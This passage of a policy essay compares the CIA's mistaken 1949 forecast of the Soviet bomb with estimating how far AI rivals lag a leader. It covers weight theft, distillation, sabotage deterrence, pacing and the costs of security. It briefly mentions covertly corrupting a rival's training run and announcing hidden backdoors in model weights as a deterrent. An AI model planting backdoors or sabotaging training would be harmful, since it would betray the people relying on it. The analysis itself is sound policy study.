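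In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov reject the claim that Soviet intelligence rather than Soviet physicists was responsible for the bomb. Yuli Khariton, its chief designer, had a reputation to defend, but he also told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Both accounts can be true, since stolen plans are useful only to people who can understand and build from them.

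The saving also depends on which part of the project finished last. If the plutonium wasn't ready until 1949, having a complete design in 1945 instead of 1948 would not have made the test any earlier, which suggests a small saving. The warning about spontaneous fission suggests a larger one, because without it Soviet physicists might have discovered the problem only after producing plutonium, and then had to redesign the bomb before they could test it.

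Captured material may have helped as much as the spies did. Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that it saved a year on their first experimental reactor. Saving a year on the reactor didn't necessarily bring the bomb test forward by a year.

### Why the estimate was so late

If espionage saved one to two years, an unaided Soviet project would have tested its bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. That is still 22 to 34 months before mid-1953. On these figures, espionage explains between a quarter and a half of the 46-month error.

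The largest remaining cause was probably a wrong belief about uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the known high-grade ore abroad, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. Analysts concluded that a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviet project back, whatever it had gained from spies or captured German scientists. Steury notes that they saw no benefit to the project from espionage until at least July 1950, months after Fuchs went to prison. Learning about the theft wasn't enough to change the estimate, because the analysts thought the uranium shortage made it irrelevant.

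Analysts had good evidence that the Soviet uranium supply was less of a bottleneck than they thought. From late 1946, an engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Shipping records showed some of it going to a Soviet uranium factory. Thirty tons of calcium a month could make up to 60 tons of uranium metal, enough for two large plutonium reactors. In June 1947, the analysts worked this out and then dismissed it, because their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves was too low to support such reactors. Their worst case put the first Soviet bomb in January 1950, only four months after the actual test.

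A year later, the CIA accepted that Soviet reserves were larger than it had thought. It raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviet Union could build by 1955 but left its forecast date for the first one unchanged. The analysts had dismissed the reactors because they thought reserves were low, so the correction should have led them to look at the calcium again.

They also read too much into a lack of evidence. The July 1949 note reported definite proof of a large heavy-water programme but not even a low-grade rumour of reactor-grade graphite. It didn't rule out a graphite reactor, and according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, one produced the plutonium for the first test. Soviet secrecy was so tight that the lack of rumours meant very little.

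Even accurate intelligence could mislead analysts about how close the Soviet Union was to a bomb. The CIA learned that in the summer of 1947 the Soviet leadership was seriously disturbed by the project's lack of progress. But Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb that year, so the project could be far behind its own schedule and still years ahead of the American estimate.

Weak organisation made these mistakes harder to correct. The CIA office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Months before the test, an outside review criticised its poor coordination of scientific intelligence. The analysts also projected Soviet progress from American, British and Canadian experience, but those countries had started without knowing whether a bomb would work.

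### What an espionage branch would have changed

An analyst in July 1949 could have added an espionage branch without knowing about Fuchs. Nunn May's case had shown that at least one scientist had passed on atomic secrets, and there was no reason to assume he was the only one. Suppose the analyst gives a 40% probability to espionage that saves the Soviet Union one year. The 40% is illustrative, and one year is at the low end of later estimates.

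For the branch without espionage, we treat mid-1953 as the middle of the official estimate and spread the probability evenly from mid-1950 to mid-1956. The espionage branch is 12 months earlier, running from mid-1949 to mid-1955. Giving it a weight of 0.4 moves the combined mean 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 months earlier, to February 1953, which is still more than three years after the first Soviet test.

A better estimate of how long the Soviets would need on their own would have helped much more. In 1946, Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, two physicists who had worked on the American bomb, estimated that a determined country could match it in about five years, according to Time's *Striking Twelve*. That gives August 1950, counting from the bombing of Hiroshima.

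| Estimate | Central date | Months after the actual test |
|---|---|---|
| Official estimate | mid-1953 | 46 |
| Official, with a 40% chance that espionage saves a year | February 1953 | 41 |
| Official, with espionage certain to save a year | mid-1952 | 34 |
| Official, with espionage certain to save two years | mid-1951 | 22 |
| Seitz and Bethe | August 1950 | 12 |
| Seitz and Bethe, with a 40% chance that espionage saves a year | March 1950 | 7 |

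Replacing the official projection with Seitz and Bethe's reduces the error by 34 months, while adding the espionage branch reduces it by five. This comparison makes Seitz and Bethe's method look better than it was, because people remember their forecast for being nearly right, and an analyst in 1949 couldn't have known which early guess to trust. Even so, the table shows that no plausible allowance for espionage would have corrected an estimate based on the wrong uranium figures.

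The espionage branch has a larger effect on the early dates, which mattered most for American military planning. The official estimate, spread out in this way, gives an 8% chance of a Soviet bomb by the end of 1950, and adding the branch raises that to 15%. The chance of a bomb by the end of 1949 rises from zero to 3%. That is still far too low, but it gives an analyst a reason to look for signs that a bomb was coming, such as unexplained shipments of calcium.

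### Bomb designs and model weights

Fissile material resembles computing power in that a thief can't copy it. A rival with stolen bomb plans still needed uranium and reactors, just as one with stolen weights still needs chips. American analysts were right that uranium was the Soviet project's main constraint, but wrong about how tight it was. In 1948 they assumed that export controls on laboratory equipment were working, as analysts today might assume about controls on AI chips. The calcium suggests that it is better to look for things a rival would buy only if it had more of the scarce input than expected. For AI, these might include power equipment or cooling systems for data centres that supposedly have no chips.

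A stolen bomb design is closer to a stolen training method than to stolen weights, because the thief still has to build the product. Beria had the plan almost four years before the Soviet test. Stolen weights are already the product, so the closest atomic equivalent would be a stolen bomb. The thief in the earlier three-branch example crosses the threshold in about a month. The one or two years that espionage saved the Soviet Union are therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating the effect of stolen research secrets, but a poor guide to weight theft.

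Stolen weights are also easier to check than stolen bomb research. In 1941, Soviet intelligence obtained a British report showing that a bomb was feasible, but Beria suspected a trap and the German army was advancing on Moscow, so nobody acted on it for almost a year. A thief who suspects that stolen weights are fake or damaged can run the model to find out.

The spies' history supports a low estimate of how often thefts become public. Of the five known wartime atomic spies named above (Fuchs, Greenglass, Hall, Nunn May and Seborer), only Nunn May had been publicly exposed when the Soviet Union tested its bomb. Five is a very small sample, and any spies who remain unidentified would lower the share. Human spies also leave different traces from hackers who copy terabytes of data.

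The Soviet test was much easier to detect than the use of a stolen model would be. Although Stalin wanted to keep it secret, the explosion released particles that aircraft could collect thousands of kilometres away. But the United States detected it only because it had begun routine monitoring that spring. A state that runs a stolen model in its own data centre produces no such signal, so its rivals might repeat an outdated estimate for years, whereas the CIA's analysts did so for three weeks after the test.

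## What decisions the estimate can support

How precise an estimate has to be depends on its use. Governments and companies may need one to decide whether to sabotage a rival's project, whether a leader has time to slow down, or how much to spend on protecting weights and outputs. For example, a 15% chance that a rival has stolen a leader's newest model is a good reason to improve security but not to bomb a data centre.

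### Sabotaging a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any major power would sabotage a rival's project before letting the rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could escalate from secretly corrupting a training run to open cyberattacks on data centres, then to missile strikes and wider hostilities. The paper's main example of a project worth stopping is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers.

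States need to know how close their rivals are to the threshold. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can find out, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but a rival can also advance through better algorithms, as DeepSeek did when its R1 model surprised American officials. States might also overestimate a rival that is stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, because it could look as if it were racing to superintelligence.

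Copying makes a missed warning more likely, because a thief can cross a threshold without the large training run that observers watch for. If crossing the threshold takes only a few copies of the model, satellite images would show nothing unusual.

Theft also makes it harder to distinguish watching a rival from attacking it. Arnold notes that spying to monitor a project is close to spying to copy it, and Hendrycks and colleagues list stolen weights as a form of covert sabotage. A leader that finds an intruder in its network may not be able to tell whether the intruder meant to monitor the project or copy it.

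In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether one state would get far enough ahead to dominate, partly because others could steal its model. They also doubt that sabotage would stop a project for long, since its owner can rebuild a data centre or train somewhere else. If one state destroys the leader's data centres after another has stolen the weights, the thief is left with the best model still running.

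The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI development, objects to the red lines. Its paper *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that deterrence fails if states can't detect when a rival crosses the line, and that AI takes over research too gradually to mark a clear crossing. A state could threaten sabotage to force inspections, but it would already need a line it can monitor to make that threat. In the war games the paper's author had seen, sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it. MIRI prefers earlier red lines, such as limits on chip production or on how many chips a state gathers in one place. These limits would also constrain a state that steals weights, because it can't copy chips, but they would do little about thresholds that need only a few copies of a model.

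Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested them by shutting down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. This is a fair answer if the thief still has to build superintelligence from the stolen model, but a weak one if the model is already dangerous, because the thief then crosses the line as soon as it gets the model running.

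How sure a state should be before it attacks depends on whether the attack would work. Let p be the probability that the rival is about to cross the threshold, s the chance that an attack stops it, H the harm this would prevent, and C the cost of the attack, including retaliation. The attack is worthwhile only if

p × s × H > C

Suppose H is ten times C. An attack certain to succeed then breaks even when p is 10%. If there is a 50% chance that the rival keeps a working copy elsewhere, s falls to 50% and the break-even point rises to 20%. In the three-branch example, the rival had a 15% chance of crossing within three months, which falls between the two break-even points. Reasonable estimates of the theft risk also ranged from 5% to 30%, so the estimate can't settle whether to attack. C could also be enormous. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed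 for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

A state risks less by threatening than by attacking, so it can threaten with less certainty. But a thief will take the threat seriously only if it believes the other state could find every copy of the weights or would punish it in another way. MIRI considers punishment more dangerous than disabling the project, because punishment could lead to a wider war. An estimate that rests mainly on suspected theft can justify closer surveillance and a private warning. To justify an attack, a state would need to know where the copies are.

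### How much of its lead a leader can spend

A leader might slow down to make its models safer, which AI companies call pacing. A leader that is six months ahead may not be able to wait six months without losing its place.

In the three-branch example, the rival needed six months on average to cross the threshold after the leader. If the leader waits six months before using its new model, the rival has a 50% chance of having crossed by then. The spendable lead is the longest delay that keeps this risk below a chosen limit. At a limit of 20%, the leader can wait about four months. At 10%, it can wait less than a month, because of the 15% chance of a recent theft.

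The risk of theft also depends on when the leader waits. If it waits before training a model, there is no new model to steal. Waiting after training to test the model privately delays rivals who would distill its outputs, but the finished weights are already on the leader's servers and could be stolen during testing.

### Whether slowing the leader slows the copier

The essay *America First* argues instead that if Chinese progress depends on American models, slower American progress would slow China too, and no treaty would be needed. The author calls this speculation and wants to know what share of each foreign release derives from American models.

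Gan's equation for a follower shows why that share matters. Suppose the rival is six months behind when the leader drops to half speed. The gaps below are in months of progress at the leader's original speed.

| Share of the rival's progress that comes from the leader | Gap after six months | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 months | the rival draws level after 12 months |
| 15% | 3.2 months | the rival draws level after about 14 months |
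| 80% | 3.9 months | the gap settles at just over two months |

The leader can stay ahead indefinitely only if it keeps advancing faster than the rival could through its own research alone. If 80% of the rival's progress comes from the leader, the leader could slow to just over a fifth of its original speed and still stay ahead. If the share is 15%, even a modest slowdown would eventually lose it the lead. The 80% is Gan's figure for everything a follower learns from the leader, and the 15% is Gavin Leech's guess for Kimi K3's gains from distilling Claude. The true share is probably above 15%, because Chinese developers also learn from published research and working products, but nobody has measured it.

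Theft can erase the gap in any row of the table. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing weights, distilling models or copying methods. Parrack still thinks the United States can afford to slow down, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one, which Parrack estimates might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On that estimate, an American laboratory that had lost its whole lead could still match its rival's pace by working at just over half its full speed.

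Parrack's argument depends on a count of chips instead of a measured gap in months, so it is less vulnerable to theft, but it assumes that export controls hold and that analysts have counted correctly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, but Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The same article notes that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen, which may explain part of the difference.

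### What companies have said about pacing

Recent statements from Anthropic rely on an estimated lead, though some of its decisions rely on it more than others. In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei answers worries about China partly by saying that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

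The length of a pause is a poor measure of how much lead it uses up. Under almost any published estimate of the lead, the six-week delay would not exhaust it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calculates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Another proposal in Amodei's essay, which would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones, would use up much more of the lead. In Lifland's model, it postpones the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. If China kept its pace, the delay to white-collar automation would use up most of a six-month lead.

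A lead of six to 12 months is too short for Amodei's larger goal unless China slows down as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and expects coordinated pacing to achieve this without giving up the American lead. The essay asks for tighter controls on chips and remote access to data centres, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. It also proposes coordination with China, which looks difficult given Beijing's reaction. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead, and that an international agreement is probably necessary.

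The same passage in the November essay says that American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. An American competitor would probably overtake a company that slowed down alone for six months. The companies can use the national lead only if they slow down together, which Amodei acknowledges may need government support.

In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra puts America's current lead over China at six to nine months and says it could be around 18 without distillation. That would make distillation worth nine to 12 months, compared with one to three for Kimi K3. Both figures could be right, because a rival that had never distilled would have fallen further behind with every release. But blocking distillation now would widen the lead only gradually. If it halved China's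 speed, a lead of 7.5 months would take 21 months to reach 18.

### Paying for protection

Better protection of weights is most valuable to a leader that wants to slow down, because it makes a sudden jump by the rival less likely. Cutting the theft probability in the three-branch example from 15% to 5% adds only 0.6 months to the mean lead, but it raises the delay the leader can take at a 10% risk of losing its lead from less than one month to about four. That delay is about three months if the rival might still steal the model later at the hazard rate used earlier.

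Protecting the weights also makes the rival's position less uncertain. In the same example, the standard deviation falls from 2.8 months to 2.3. Protecting outputs also helps, since a rival that can't distil has to rely more on its own chips and staff, which outsiders can partly observe. But protection doesn't always narrow an estimate. If new defences cut the chance of theft from 90% to 50%, the leader is safer but the analyst is less sure whether the rival has the weights. Defences also can't narrow an estimate unless analysts know the defences work.

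Security measures can reduce the lead they are meant to protect. A measure that slows research by 5% sets the leader back 0.6 months over a year. If a theft would immediately cut the gap from seven months to two, the measure has to lower the annual risk of theft by 12 percentage points to preserve as much lead, on average, as it loses. The required reduction is larger if the thief would soon fall behind again, and smaller if the main worry is misuse of the stolen model.

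Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to stop a superpower from stealing weights. They argue that trying could take years of extreme effort and drive away foreign researchers, and that at most American AI companies a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals. They would settle for stopping terrorists and disloyal insiders. This is a strong argument against mass dismissals but a weak one against limiting how much data can leave a data centre, which affects few researchers. They also suggest an easy deterrent. A company could announce that it has hidden backdoors in its weights, whether or not it has, because a thief would struggle to prove that a stolen model contains none.

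Very strong protection could frighten a trailing state. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging their rivals or stealing their best models. Pruet and colleagues expect a state to be less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond. A leading state can reduce this danger by telling other states more about what its models can do while keeping the weights secure.

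Hiding a model's reasoning to make distillation harder also gives outside researchers less to study, and stricter customer checks inconvenience many people who have no plans to distil anything. Safety measures can conflict with security. For example, Amodei wants independent evaluators to have access similar to an employee's, which would increase the number of people who could leak secrets, though the evaluators wouldn't need to be able to copy the weights.

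The damage from a theft depends on which model is stolen, so a developer doesn't have to protect every model equally. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* treats the theft of GPT-4's weights as unimportant compared with the theft of a far more capable future system. But strong defences take years to build, so developers have to pay for them before that system exists. Those defences may also cost more than a company would choose to spend, because the company would bear only part of the country's losses from a theft.

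### A checklist for other people's estimates

1. **What did the analysts measure?** They should name the threshold, the skill and the frontier.
2. **Is the figure a lag or a waiting time?** The difference matters most if the leader might slow down.
3. **How likely is an early crossing?** A most probable date is of little use to someone deciding whether to wait three months.
4. **Where does copying enter?** The estimate should count distillation once and treat past and future theft separately.
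5. **What would the analysts expect to see if they were wrong?** If the rival could hide a theft or a crossing, a lack of reports means little.
6. **How many separate sources are there?** Several agencies may be repeating one company's logs.
7. **Who wants the number to be large or small?** Anthropic, for example, has used the threat from distillation to argue for tighter export controls, as Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports. An interested source can still be right, but its figures need outside support.
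8. **Would the decision change within the stated range?** If it would, the decision-maker needs better evidence or an option that is easier to reverse.
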